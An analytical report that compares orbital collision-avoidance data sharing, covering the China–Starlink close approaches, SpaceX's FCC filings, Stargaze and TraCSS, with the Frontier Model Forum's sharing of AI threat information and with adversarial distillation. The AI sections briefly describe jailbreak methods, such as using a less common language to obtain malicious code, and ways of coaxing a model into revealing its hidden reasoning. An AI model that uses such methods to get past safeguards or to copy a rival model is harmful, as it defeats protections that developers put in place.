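The two governments' statements about the emails contradict each other, and the public record does not show who is right. Zhao gave no dates or addresses in the remarks that either outlet quotes. The messages could have gone to an inbox that nobody checked. The Aeolus case shows that this can happen even between operators on good terms. But Zhao places the emails after the avoidance manoeuvres, so even by China's account they did not help prevent a collision.

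On the American side, data may have flowed only one way, from SpaceX to the State Department. Bill Gerstenmaier, a SpaceX vice president, said in November 2021 that the company checked for close approaches to both the International Space Station and Tiangong. According to The Space Review, he added that SpaceX gave the department information but that he was unaware of what it did with it. He did not say whether SpaceX had passed on warnings about these two passes. Since the United States says it sent no emergency notification in either case, there is no evidence that any such warning reached the people flying Tiangong.

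### How the two sides could judge the risk so differently

China moved its crewed station because it judged the passes dangerous, while the United States judged a collision too unlikely to warrant a warning. Both judgments could have been reasonable given what each country knew. Neither published its calculations, but the formula for collision probability shows how widely two estimates can differ.

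This example assumes a predicted miss distance of 1 km and a combined radius of 20 m for the two objects, since the core module alone is 16.6 m long and had other spacecraft docked to it. An analyst working with a combined position uncertainty (σ) of 1,000 m would calculate a collision probability of about 1.2 in 10,000, just above the usual manoeuvre threshold. If precise data on both spacecraft reduced σ to 100 m, the probability at the same miss distance would be practically zero.

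Probability dilution could also produce a low estimate. If σ were 3,000 m, the probability would be about 2 in 100,000, below the usual threshold. The American reply doesn't give the uncertainty of its estimates, so outsiders can't tell whether they were low because the spacecraft would clearly miss each other or because the data were poor.

Each side probably knew its own spacecraft's plans better than the other's. SpaceX had promised to send the US military Starlink's planned paths, while the military used its own tracking for Tiangong. China knew what the station would do but described Starlink-2305's plans as unknown.

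The disagreement about the threshold is harder to settle with data. Weeden, by then at the Secure World Foundation, a group that works on space sustainability, told Breaking Defense that he agreed with China that no operator can decide alone what counts as close. American regulations set no threshold at which a company had to move its satellite. A Space Command spokesperson said that the military had no separate warning criteria for crewed spacecraft.

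SpaceX had nevertheless promised NASA a much wider margin for the International Space Station. Under their agreement, SpaceX tries to keep Starlink satellites out of a box that extends 2 km above and below the station and 25 km in the other directions. If McDowell's estimates are right, the predicted passes of Tiangong would have fallen well inside such a box. SpaceX would then have had to try to avoid them if the station had been NASA's, even though the United States considered a collision too unlikely to warn China. The box is meant to catch approaches early, so a pass inside it doesn't mean that a collision was likely.

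### Whether Starlink's data would have been enough

No collision occurred in 2021, but informal sharing was not the reason. China moved the station based on its own calculations, and there is no record of the operators exchanging information before either manoeuvre. If the American assessment was right, China used fuel and disrupted a crewed mission to avoid a danger that better data might have ruled out. If China's was right, the astronauts' safety depended on China's own tracking and on Starlink-1095 not moving into the station's path.

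SpaceX was producing the data that China lacked, and its agreement with NASA committed it to sending these ephemerides to the US military through Space-Track from January 2021, months before either pass. It is less clear whether China could have downloaded them. According to the American note, a free Space-Track account would have given China other operators' contact details and the results of screenings for its own spacecraft, but the note does not mention access to Starlink's ephemeris files.

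In February 2022 the State Department was still urging China to register for and maintain an account, which suggests that China's station operators were not using one. SpaceX publishes Starlink's trajectories today, but that doesn't establish what a Chinese user could obtain in 2021. The documents support only the conclusion that China could have found SpaceX's contact details and at least some warnings through an existing channel. There is no sign that China used it.

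Ephemerides would have helped most in October. A file with the planned climb of Starlink-2305 would have given China much of the information it said in its note that it lacked, and the station moved almost 19 hours before the predicted pass, which left time for the two sides to confer. In July the station moved less than three and a half hours before the pass, and at three uploads a day the latest file could have been up to eight hours old.

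The satellite might also have left its published path. Ted Muelhaupt of the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, warned at a workshop in March 2021 that operators of automated constellations may not know when one of their satellites manoeuvres, SpaceNews reported. He said each small manoeuvre can invalidate the prediction others rely on. Starlink-1095's apparent manoeuvre in July may be an example. An ephemeris also would not have settled which spacecraft should move. SpaceX and NASA already exchanged data but still needed a separate rule for that.

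China would also have had to believe the file. In Global Times' *Two close encounters of Starlink satellites possibly aimed to test China’s sensibility* (2021), the aerospace expert Huang Zhicheng said he could not rule out that SpaceX had brought the satellites close to see whether China could track them. Neither note contains evidence for this. But an operator who suspects a rival of testing its defences will hesitate to leave astronauts on a path that is safe only if the rival keeps to its published plan. China could have checked the file against its own tracking, though tracking confirms a manoeuvre only after it has begun.

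The dispute led to some data sharing. In February 2022 China began publishing basic orbital data for Tiangong every day, in the form of two-line elements. The State Department called this a positive first step but asked for fuller data of the kind NASA provides for the International Space Station.

### China's first offer to move

NASA and China's space agency had little practice in coordinating because of an American law, the Wolf Amendment. *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* explains that the law prevents most direct dealings between NASA and Chinese state bodies. Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, told a conference in Sydney on 2 October 2025 that for years, when NASA predicted a conjunction with a Chinese satellite, it sent a note asking China to keep the satellite on course while NASA moved its own. NASA often got no reply, and in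 one case China moved its satellite anyway, luckily without harm.

Drew then announced that the Chinese agency had contacted NASA the day before. It had found a conjunction between one of its satellites and one of NASA's, recommended that NASA not manoeuvre, and offered to move its own satellite. The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety* reports that he called this the first time China had reached out in this way. His account is compatible with Zhao's claim about emails in 2021, because Zhao described complaints after the event, not an offer to coordinate a manoeuvre.

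China had to tell NASA only which approach it was worried about and who would move, but the warning also suggested that China's tracking was now good enough to find such approaches on its own.

China's interests had changed since 2021. It was launching two large constellations, Guowang and Thousand Sails, so it had more satellites to lose and more to gain from other operators' cooperation. The Space Review leaves open whether this or a sincere concern for the orbital environment explained the message. A single message is not enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether China will keep sending them.

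Companies at the same conference said they lacked contact details for other operators. Josef Koller, who led space safety for Amazon's satellite network, said that Amazon and its rival SpaceX shared ephemerides and manoeuvre plans. But Amazon had contact details for the operators of only half of the roughly 1,500 working satellites that passed through its planned orbits. When Amazon phoned a Korean operator about a conjunction, the person who answered said, "No, I didn't order anything from Amazon," and a Korean-speaking colleague had to sort it out. Peng Zhang of the Chinese satellite company GalaxySpace said his firm did not know whom to call about satellite operations either.

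### The 200-metre pass of December 2025

Two months later, one of nine satellites that the Chinese company CAS Space had launched from the Gobi Desert on 10 December 2025 passed close to Starlink-6079. The pass occurred at about 03:30 UTC on 12 December, at an altitude of 560 km. Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president for Starlink engineering, put the distance at 200 m. In a post quoted in China in Space's *SpaceX Alleges Close Approach of China-Launched Satellite to Starlink Constellation*, he wrote that, as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with the operators of satellites already in orbit. He blamed most of the risk in space on this lack of coordination.

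CAS Space replied that it uses ground-based tracking to choose launch times that avoid known satellites and debris, and that it treats this as mandatory. It later added that if the pass happened about 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, its mission had already ended and coordination was up to the satellites' operators. Jiemian News' *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach* also quotes Cao Meng, a vice president of Emposat, which provided tracking and control for nearly all the satellites on board. He said the distance needed checking because American tracking of Chinese objects relies on outside observation and may be inaccurate.

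Jonathan's Space Report (2026), McDowell's newsletter, supports part of each side's case. McDowell agrees that two days after launch falls outside the usual period for predicting launch risks. But he says the incident shows why operators, including Chinese ones, should publish their ephemerides. American tracking data on the new object came too late for SpaceX to move its satellite, even though the US Space Force catalogued this launch faster than similar ones.

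The launch company may therefore have been the wrong target for SpaceX's complaint. Under best practices that SpaceX has signed, a satellite's operator should start sharing its ephemeris within hours of release, early enough to cover this pass. McDowell thinks the object may have been UAE-813, a satellite for the United Arab Emirates' space agency. If he is right, better contact between SpaceX and CAS Space might not have been enough, because SpaceX needed the ephemeris from the satellite's operator before the Americans had tracked the object well enough to predict its path.

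On 17 December a Starlink satellite failed and released debris. *Starlink's First Space Debris Event* criticises SpaceX and the US government for saying that the debris posed no risk to the International Space Station without assessing the risk to Tiangong. China soon complained about Starlink again, citing both the new debris and the two approaches of 2021, according to China in Space's *China Lodges Informal Complaint Against Starlink, U.S. Commercial Satellite Constellations*.

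## Starlink's public trajectories and the Stargaze exchange

SpaceX, the largest operator in low orbit, is now a major source of the data that its competitors use to avoid collisions. It publishes the planned path of every Starlink satellite, and in 2026 it opened Stargaze, a free warning service, to operators who share their own paths in return. When SpaceX complained that a newly launched satellite had passed 200 m from Starlink-6079, it was asking other operators to publish their planned paths too.

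### What SpaceX publishes

SpaceX updates Starlink's ephemerides (predicted trajectories) every hour and shares them publicly, according to SpaceX's *Stargaze*. The files it uploads to its own exchange platform cover the next seven days. It also sends copies to Space-Track, the US military's website. SpaceX's *Satellite Operators* describes a slower schedule for Space-Track, with three uploads a day that each cover 72 hours.

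A sample file in SpaceX's *Trajectories*, part of the platform's documentation, illustrates what competitors can learn. It lists the position and velocity of Starlink-37547 minute by minute on 6 May 2026, with an uncertainty of about a metre in each direction at the start. It also includes a planned manoeuvre to avoid a collision. About 20 minutes into the file, the thrusters fire for 990 seconds and add roughly 0.3 m/s in the direction of travel.

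That small push puts the satellite about 5 km behind its old schedule on every orbit. The file contains nothing about the satellite's customers, antennas or internet traffic.

SpaceX also staffs a phone line around the clock for other operators, and any email sent to its "High Urgency" address pages the staff on duty. In 2019, a paging fault kept SpaceX from answering ESA about ESA's Aeolus satellite.

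### How Starlink satellites decide to move

According to DLR's *Collision avoidance*, many operators keep analysts on call to decide whether to move a satellite, while SpaceX leaves the decision to software that compares the probability of collision with a threshold. SpaceX's *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* describes how the company also plans Starlink's paths in advance to avoid crewed space stations, and replans if the predictions change.

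NASA's Starling mission is a group of four satellites that plan their own manoeuvres. NASA extended the mission to include Starlink so it could test how such satellites can coordinate.

SpaceX reports Starlink's manoeuvres every six months to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator that licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies. In its filing of 1 July 2026, SpaceX (2026) reported 65,137 manoeuvres by its first-generation satellites and 142,015 by its second generation between December 2025 and May 2026. The total was 207,152, or one manoeuvre per satellite every eight to ten days. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* gives a total of 148,696 for the previous six months, so the number rose by 39%.

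Very few of the 207,152 approaches would have ended in a collision, although that headline makes the manoeuvres sound like narrow escapes. If every approach had been exactly at SpaceX's threshold, a collision probability of 3 in 10 million, ignoring them all would have caused about 0.06 collisions on average.

The real figure could be much higher, because some approaches were riskier than SpaceX's threshold. SpaceX does not publish how the probabilities were distributed, or how many approaches would have reached the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000. It also uses criteria based on miss distance, so it may have made some manoeuvres when the probability was below its own threshold.

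The number of manoeuvres also depends on data quality. For two objects with a combined radius of 10 m, the collision probability formula gives the distances below which a satellite would move.

| Uncertainty σ | Moves at 1 in 10,000 if the predicted miss is below | Moves at 3 in 10 million if the predicted miss is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 280 m | 440 m |
| 1,000 m | Never moves | 3.2 km |

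In the bottom row, SpaceX's strict threshold helps because a Starlink satellite would still move despite probability dilution. However, the threshold also leads to many unnecessary manoeuvres. If passes are spread evenly around the satellite, the number within a given distance grows with the square of that distance, so the poorer data would cause about 50 times as many manoeuvres in the same traffic. Some of the 207,152 manoeuvres therefore resulted from poor tracking or missing ephemerides, though the filing does not show how many.

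A raw count can make a careful operator look dangerous. SpaceX complains that it cannot compare its rate with the rest of the industry's because few other operators have to report theirs. An AI developer could also look dangerous if it monitors its models closely, finds more near misses than its rivals, and publishes the number.

SpaceX also reports that, outside special agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months. SpaceX's lower threshold for moving makes a low number likely, because an operator who waits for a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 will often find that the Starlink satellite has already moved. The number is therefore weak evidence that other operators leave collision avoidance to SpaceX.

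The figure excludes agreements that SpaceX makes with operators whose satellites pass through Starlink's altitudes. Under these agreements, the other operator is responsible for moving well before the close approach. SpaceX takes over nearer the time and can deal with any remaining risk if the other satellite hasn't moved far enough or at all. The two sides do not have to talk before every manoeuvre, but SpaceX acknowledges that this makes it hard to count how often the other operators move.

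### Problems with other operators' data

Much of the filing is about the data SpaceX receives, or fails to receive, from other operators. It describes several problems:

- Many spacecraft on Space-Track have no operator ephemeris or covariance, and operators often fail to provide consistent contact details.
- Some operators of manoeuvring satellites stop uploading ephemerides for long periods.
- Some share ephemerides only before a planned manoeuvre, or after radar data have already revealed a dangerous approach.
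- Others give too little notice for anyone to screen the new path, or manoeuvre without sharing a path at all.
- Some files contain physically implausible trajectories, such as a suborbital path for a satellite in a stable circular orbit.
- Some ephemerides differ greatly from the path the satellite actually takes, or understate their uncertainty.

Understated uncertainty can be worse than missing data. If an operator reports a σ of 100 m when the true value is 1,000 m, the calculated collision probability at a predicted miss distance of 500 m is more than 2,000 times too low. For a combined radius of 10 m, even a Starlink satellite would stay on course based on the false value, when the true one would have led it to move.

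Voluntary norms already cover most of these problems. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Data and Information Policy and User Agreement* (2025) cites a Space Safety Coalition code under which operators should exchange at least contact details, ephemerides, manoeuvre plans and information on whether their satellites can manoeuvre. But the code helps little if an operator uploads a bad file or stops uploading.

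SpaceX makes these claims about other companies in a document that asks the FCC to impose similar reporting duties on its competitors. It rarely says which operator made which mistake, so the others have few specific claims to answer. Amazon has had similar trouble, which gives some outside support to the complaint about contact details. But SpaceX gives no figures for how many files were implausible or how far satellites strayed from their published paths.

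The filing names CAS Space's December 2025 launch as the source of three failures to reduce collision risk. CAS Space had already disputed its responsibility after the Starlink-6079 pass. SpaceX blames both the operators and a gap in the system. Required launch screening ends before the military has catalogued the new satellites, so they can go unscreened for a day to several weeks.

SpaceX tries to reduce this risk by releasing its own satellites at an average altitude of about 300 km, where there are few other working spacecraft. It also arranges temporary catalogue numbers before launch so it can upload ephemerides soon after release. Early uploads are even more important for satellites released directly into another operator's working orbits, because they can't wait in a less crowded region first.

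The three failures are among 22 events in which a Starlink satellite did not reduce the collision risk to its target by manoeuvring. The filing attributes them to the following causes:

| Cause | Events |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking, mostly of objects that do not manoeuvre | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites without enough screening or trajectory data | 5 |
| Space-Track outage that delayed a warning | 3 |
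| Operator's ephemeris too inaccurate | 1 |
| No ephemeris from a manoeuvring satellite's operator | 1 |

Only the last two events clearly resulted from bad or missing data from the operator of a manoeuvring satellite. Earlier uploads might have prevented the five involving new satellites. Five of the 12 radar cases involved RBSP A, a retired NASA probe with long booms and an elongated orbit. Nobody could have uploaded a flight plan for it, so better tracking would have helped more than better cooperation.

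The table counts only approaches that Starlink failed to handle adequately. It leaves out successful manoeuvres that could have been avoided with better data. Missing ephemerides may therefore waste more fuel than these 22 events suggest.

### Tracking satellites with star cameras

SpaceX developed Stargaze partly to fill gaps in ground-based tracking. It uses star trackers, small cameras that a satellite uses to work out its orientation from the stars. Other satellites and debris cross the cameras' view, and software combines these sightings to estimate the objects' orbits.

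SpaceX uses nearly 30,000 star trackers, which record about 30 million sightings of orbiting objects a day. Ground systems typically observe an object only a few times a day. Stargaze uses the sightings to predict where the objects will go, screens them for conjunctions and issues warnings within minutes.

SpaceX describes a close approach in late 2025 between a Starlink satellite and another company's satellite, whose operator did not share ephemerides. Until five hours beforehand, the predicted miss distance was about 9,000 m. The other satellite then manoeuvred, which cut the predicted distance to about 60 m. Stargaze detected the change and sent new warnings, and within an hour of the detection the Starlink satellite had planned an avoidance manoeuvre.

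With a combined radius of 10 m and a σ of 100 m, the probability of collision would have risen from practically zero to about 4 in 1,000, which is 40 times the usual threshold. SpaceX does not publish its own calculation or name the other satellite, so outsiders cannot easily check its account. The event was evidently not the Starlink-6079 pass, since SpaceX got no useful warning of that pass in time to move.

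SpaceX argues that slower tracking or waiting for human approval might have prevented the satellite from reacting in time. But the satellite would not have needed to react if the other operator had first checked its new path against Starlink's public trajectories and chosen a safer one.

### What operators give and receive

SpaceX announced Stargaze in January 2026 and promised other operators free access to its data (Breaking Defense, *SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system*, 2026). More than a dozen operators were already testing the exchange platform behind it. SatNews reported that SpaceX opened the service to outside operators on 25 August 2026.

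Operators must submit their own ephemerides to receive the service's warnings, which are based on Stargaze's tracking and on other participants' ephemerides. They can get Starlink's trajectories without joining, because SpaceX publishes them.

To join, an operator's staff must sign SpaceX's terms of service, according to SpaceX's *Quick-Start Guide*. SpaceX recommends that they give other users an email address and phone number. They then upload a "definitive" trajectory, visible to all users, that shows the path the operator intends the satellite to fly, including planned manoeuvres. An operator can also screen a private "hypothetical" trajectory before deciding whether to use it. Results usually arrive in less than a minute, according to SpaceX's *Space Safety Platform Documentation*.

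The platform rejects submitted files with basic errors, such as a trajectory that goes below the Earth's surface or a speed above 70 km/s. These checks would catch some of the implausible files that SpaceX complains about, but not a plausible path that the satellite fails to follow. Operators can omit covariance, but the platform then gives no probability of collision. The platform also treats an operator's latest definitive trajectory as the best estimate of the satellite's path, so a bad update can replace a good one.

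The reciprocity condition gives operators a good reason to share, because they can get valuable tracking data in return for a file that a well-run operator should already have. But it can leave operators that do not share without Stargaze's warnings, and a collision between two of their satellites would create debris that endangers members' satellites too. Starlink itself still has some protection under the condition, because SpaceX moves its own satellites when nobody replies.

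### The risks of relying on SpaceX

SpaceX operates Stargaze, sets the rules for joining and owns many of the satellites that appear in its warnings. Users can see the warnings Stargaze's tracking produces for their own satellites, but they cannot inspect the trajectories used to generate them. A competitor that disagrees with SpaceX about an object's position has to check the estimate against another source.

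SpaceX could also change its terms. It promises that the platform will always be free to participating operators, but that promise does not guarantee that they will keep the same access or data. Satcat's *Starlink STC Access*, the documentation for an outside tool that connects to the platform, says that Starlink's systems and policies determine what happens to information after users submit it.

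A technical failure would affect many operators at once if they all depended on a single service. The Space-Track outage did this on a small scale, delaying the warnings in three of Starlink's 22 failures. Operators can reduce the risk by uploading the same ephemeris to several services, which takes little effort once they automate it.

Loss of secrecy is probably a smaller concern. Stargaze can observe a competitor's satellite whether or not its operator joins, although joining reveals planned manoeuvres earlier. An AI developer would risk more by sending jailbreaks to an exchange run by a rival, because the rival could learn which attacks work on the developer's models.

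TraCSS offers a public alternative. Anyone can download operators' ephemerides with covariance without an account, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Overview Presentation May 2026* (2026). Only satellite operators can access SpaceX's programming interface. SpaceX also uses TraCSS, which it joined as the tenth test user.

TraCSS has taken longer to develop than planned. Its first version sent warnings to test users through Space-Track in September 2024, and later versions could send them directly. The Office of Space Commerce wrote in *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User* that it expected to release the full system in January 2026. Jewett reported that budget "uncertainty" was still keeping it in pilot mode in August.

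It is also unclear how the government plans to pay for these services. The Office of Space Commerce has described TraCSS as free of direct user fees. But SatNews' *Orbital Tolls?* (2026) describes an executive order of December 2025 as the start of a move from the military's free service to one that charges commercial operators. If the public service charged fees while Stargaze stayed free, small companies would have a strong reason to rely on SpaceX.

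Operators using TraCSS would still depend on the American government, which a foreign operator might trust no more than an American company. But as a public service, TraCSS has no satellite business to protect, and its open ephemerides let outsiders check at least part of the evidence behind its warnings.

### How voluntary commitments became licence conditions

SpaceX volunteered to write its reports to the FCC and presents them as voluntary, but the cover letter cites commitments that the FCC included in two orders. These are the April 2021 order modifying Starlink's licence and the December 2022 order authorising second-generation satellites. After that, SpaceX could no longer simply stop reporting when it became inconvenient.

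Besides the number of manoeuvres, SpaceX has to tell the FCC which satellites it removes from service, which satellites re-enter the atmosphere, and when its collision-avoidance system fails. It must file an additional report on its first-generation satellites if three or more disposals fail within a year. It also has to cooperate with NASA and report on its progress. The FCC thus turned one company's promises into a source of evidence about its safety, though few other operators have to publish the same information.

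SpaceX wants the FCC to apply these reporting duties to all operators, including foreign-licensed companies that offer service in the United States. This would make comparisons fairer. It would also place a burden on competitors that SpaceX already bears, though that doesn't make the request unreasonable.

On 22 July 2026, three weeks after the filing, the FCC adopted a broader duty to share. It replaced its old satellite rules, Part 25, with a new Part 100 that requires operators to share space situational awareness data, which describe where objects are in orbit and where they are going (FCC, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) traces the reform to a proposal from October 2025, so SpaceX's July filing did not start it. Most of the package removed regulations, but Breaking Defense (2026) describes data sharing as a new obligation.

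The FCC has not finished deciding how the exchange should work, and the same order lists ephemeris sharing and reporting among the subjects for further rulemaking. SpaceX had also suggested that regulators evaluate the quality of operators' ephemerides. Without such checks, an operator might meet a duty to share with a late or misleading file.

SpaceQ (2026) reports that the data-sharing requirements also apply, with an exception, to Canadian operators seeking access to the American market. Such exceptions matter because a company can choose where to license its satellites. According to New Space Economy, the FCC's earlier debris rules let foreign operators show compliance through direct oversight by their national regulator, and the FCC rejected SpaceX's objection to this.

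Sharing among satellite operators is therefore less voluntary than it was in the Space Data Association's early years. American operators now face a licensing requirement, and the FCC has some power over foreign operators that want access to the American market. But it has little leverage over a Chinese or Russian operator that does not want to serve American customers.

### Operators that still withhold their data

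In October 2026 SpaceX publicly urged all operators to share their flight paths and planned manoeuvres. Starlink had encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites that year, but only about half of their operators shared flight-path data, according to WFTV. Over six months, SpaceX recorded about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre.

That is about 900 a day, which shows how often a recent manoeuvre may have made the available prediction unreliable. SpaceX says tracking systems can lose a satellite for hours or days after a manoeuvre. Like the manoeuvre count, this figure is not a count of near collisions, and the published figures do not include how close the satellites came or how many approaches led Starlink to move.

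Payload, a space news outlet, reports a much lower figure than SpaceX's, with only 3–4% of the world's satellite operators openly sharing their ephemerides. Both figures may be right, because SpaceX's covers only operators of manoeuvring satellites that Starlink encountered, and an operator can share data with a safety service without publishing it openly. Neither figure measures whether the files are accurate or arrive on time.

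At the International Astronautical Congress in Turkey, Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX vice president who had complained about the December pass, showed a chart of operators that withhold ephemerides. Chinese and Russian organisations stood out, but the chart also included some from the United States, Europe and Japan, according to *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (Sayers, 2026).

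Sayers found no official explanation for the secrecy and suspects political tensions and restrictions on sharing data between trade rivals. Some operators may also want to protect commercial secrets or avoid liability, concerns that operators raised with the Space Data Association. A military operator may want to hide where its satellite will be next week, even if others can see where it is today. Some small operators may lack the equipment or staff to produce good ephemerides.

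These operators need different incentives. Free software and warnings could help a small company that lacks money, and a licence condition could persuade one that wants American customers. Neither is likely to sway a government that considers its satellites' movements a military secret. To avoid those satellites, SpaceX will still have to rely on tracking and be ready to move its own.

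## The Frontier Model Forum: what six AI developers agreed to share

SpaceX can track a satellite and move its own satellites out of the way even if the other operator withholds its flight path, but AI developers can't observe each other's systems like this. If Google discovers a jailbreak that also works on OpenAI's models, OpenAI has to find it independently or learn of it from Google, an outside researcher or an attacker. The main arrangement for sharing such findings is a voluntary agreement among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

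### What the agreement covers

From the start, the founders wanted the Forum to set up secure channels for safety information, but its members did not announce a signed agreement until 28 March 2025. Lawyers and technical experts from the companies had spent the previous year defining its scope and legal protections, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum also tried out the process on findings that members were publishing anyway, helping to notify researchers at the other companies about Anthropic's findings on several jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat reports. These trials tested the channel but not whether a company would share something it preferred to keep secret.

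The agreement deals with serious risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Members can share three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards or make it unsafe in some other way. A developer might report that its model refuses to write malicious code in English but writes it when the request is in a less common language.
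- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. A developer might pass on the network addresses that a criminal group uses to open accounts.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. A developer might warn the others that a model it is still testing can break into company networks by itself.

Sharing information about a threat does a company little harm, because the information is mostly about the attacker. Reporting a vulnerability may be embarrassing, but the company can fix the flaw first. A warning about a capability reveals much more about the company itself.

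Anthropic's Mythos model illustrates the problem. Chris Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, says in written testimony to Congress that it was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, which tests whether an AI agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic published the result in April 2026. If rivals had learned of it a few months earlier, they could have prepared safeguards for their own models, but they could also have moved more staff and computing power into cyber training to catch up.

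The Forum's public descriptions of the agreement mention neither a duty to contribute nor a reciprocity condition like those of the Space Data Association and Stargaze. Because the Forum has just six members, they may notice when one receives information without sharing any, but they can't easily tell whether that company is hiding something or has found nothing to report.

### Limits on the use of shared information

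The Frontier Model Forum published a list of nine permitted uses in May 2026:

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of threats and build profiles of attackers |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Look for unusual behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |
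| Safeguards | Strengthen its defences against known attacks |
| Incident response | Plan its response to particular threats in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design tests for safety and security risks |
| Safe development of models | Guide safety work in development, including by generating training data to close known safety gaps |
| Safety research | Advance research and support independent evaluations |
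| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |

A company that receives a jailbreak from another developer can train its own model to resist it, but can't use the jailbreak to copy the other developer's model. This distinction is fairly clear when the company is detecting attackers or repairing weaknesses.

It is less clear for evaluations and research. To find out whether a model is dangerously good at hacking, a company has to get it to hack as well as it can. The tasks that measure this could also help the company train a model that is better at hacking.

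The Forum says its legal and technical systems protect members' intellectual property. Its public descriptions do not mention penalties for misuse or anyone who checks how recipients use the information. The agreement itself may contain penalties, as the Space Data Association's contract does.

### Who belongs and who does not

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose AI systems) at scale. According to the Forum's *Membership*, it must also publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing those risks, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. The company must fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

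These conditions make it easier for members to trust each other, but they also exclude companies that could benefit from the warnings. A small developer may have few people looking for jailbreaks, and so may have more need for other companies' findings.

The Forum still had the same six members in September 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists no new ones since Amazon and Meta. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that the members include neither SpaceXAI nor any startups or smaller companies. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, develops the Grok models and has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. SpaceX urges every satellite operator to share its flight paths, but it does not take part in the main exchange among American AI developers, which could reveal much more about the company than flight paths do.

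The Forum has no Chinese members, although DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax all develop advanced models and the published criteria do not rule out foreign companies. Even if these companies met the criteria, the law might make it hard to share information with them. Meserole told Congress that companies need clearer guidance on what they can share with each other under export-control and antitrust law.

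In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to pilot information sharing with outside parties, starting with other frontier AI companies. It was still working on this in May. Its list of publications in September included no announcement of a pilot, although one could have begun privately.

Three Forum members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, hope to launch a separate body by early 2027 that would set AI safety standards without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such standards could make companies' tests easier to compare, but the plan is not a trial of information sharing between the Forum and non-members.

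### What members have shared so far

The fullest public account of the first year is a short update from February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It says members have shared information under the agreement, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this helped them make their models safer.

The Forum also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A question about how a piece of malware spreads, for example, might come from someone defending a hospital's network or planning to attack it. Answering every such question would help attackers, but refusing them all would make a model useless to defenders. The resources include guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing the models.

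These resources are useful even if no company reveals a secret. Every developer has to decide which dual-use prompts to refuse, and an attacker can take a refused question to whichever model is most permissive. Common test data would let the companies see where their models differ.

The update does not show how many items members shared, how quickly they shared them, which companies contributed or what they held back. A collection of jailbreaks could contain ten serious attacks or thousands of small variations on old ones. One company could have supplied nearly everything. The Forum wrote in May that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but did not describe any.

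It is also unclear how much members have shared about capabilities of concern. The February update says they shared the covered information, which includes this category, but its specific examples are jailbreaks, vulnerabilities and safety protocols. An outsider can't tell whether a member has ever warned the other members about a dangerous capability before announcing it.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, said the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. The February update clarified this a little by naming some kinds of shared material, but outsiders still had to rely on the Forum's own judgement of its success.

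The Forum has good reasons to keep much of this confidential. A published jailbreak would help attackers, and a list of contributors could make the most careful company look the least safe. Meserole argues that sharing should focus on meaningful information rather than volume, so publishing a count of reports might reward companies for sending trivial ones. But the Forum could publish the typical delay between finding a serious jailbreak and warning other members without revealing the jailbreak or who found it. It could also publish how many members contributed each year.

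The evidence so far shows that six competitors can run a confidential channel and that they share some technical material through it. It doesn't show whether they share the most important information or whether warnings arrive in time to prevent harm. SpaceX's reports on Starlink also have gaps, but outsiders can use them to count the network's manoeuvres and examine its failures.

### How a rival can copy a model through its answers

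The best-known use of the Forum's channel concerns distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and train the student to earn better grades.

Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In adversarial distillation, a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs, against the rival's terms of service. The developer can then reproduce some of the rival model's abilities without obtaining the model itself, and for less than it would cost to develop them from scratch.

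Many of the prompts most useful for copying a model ask it to explain its reasoning. AI companies usually hide most of the reasoning their models produce before answering, because it is valuable training material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several ways around this, such as asking a model to criticise someone else's reasoning or explain how it grades an answer. These requests also have innocent uses. A physics teacher may want a worked solution for the same reason as someone copying the model, because it is easier to learn from than an answer alone.

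On 23 February 2026, the day the Forum published its brief, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges:

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading and politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |
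| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |

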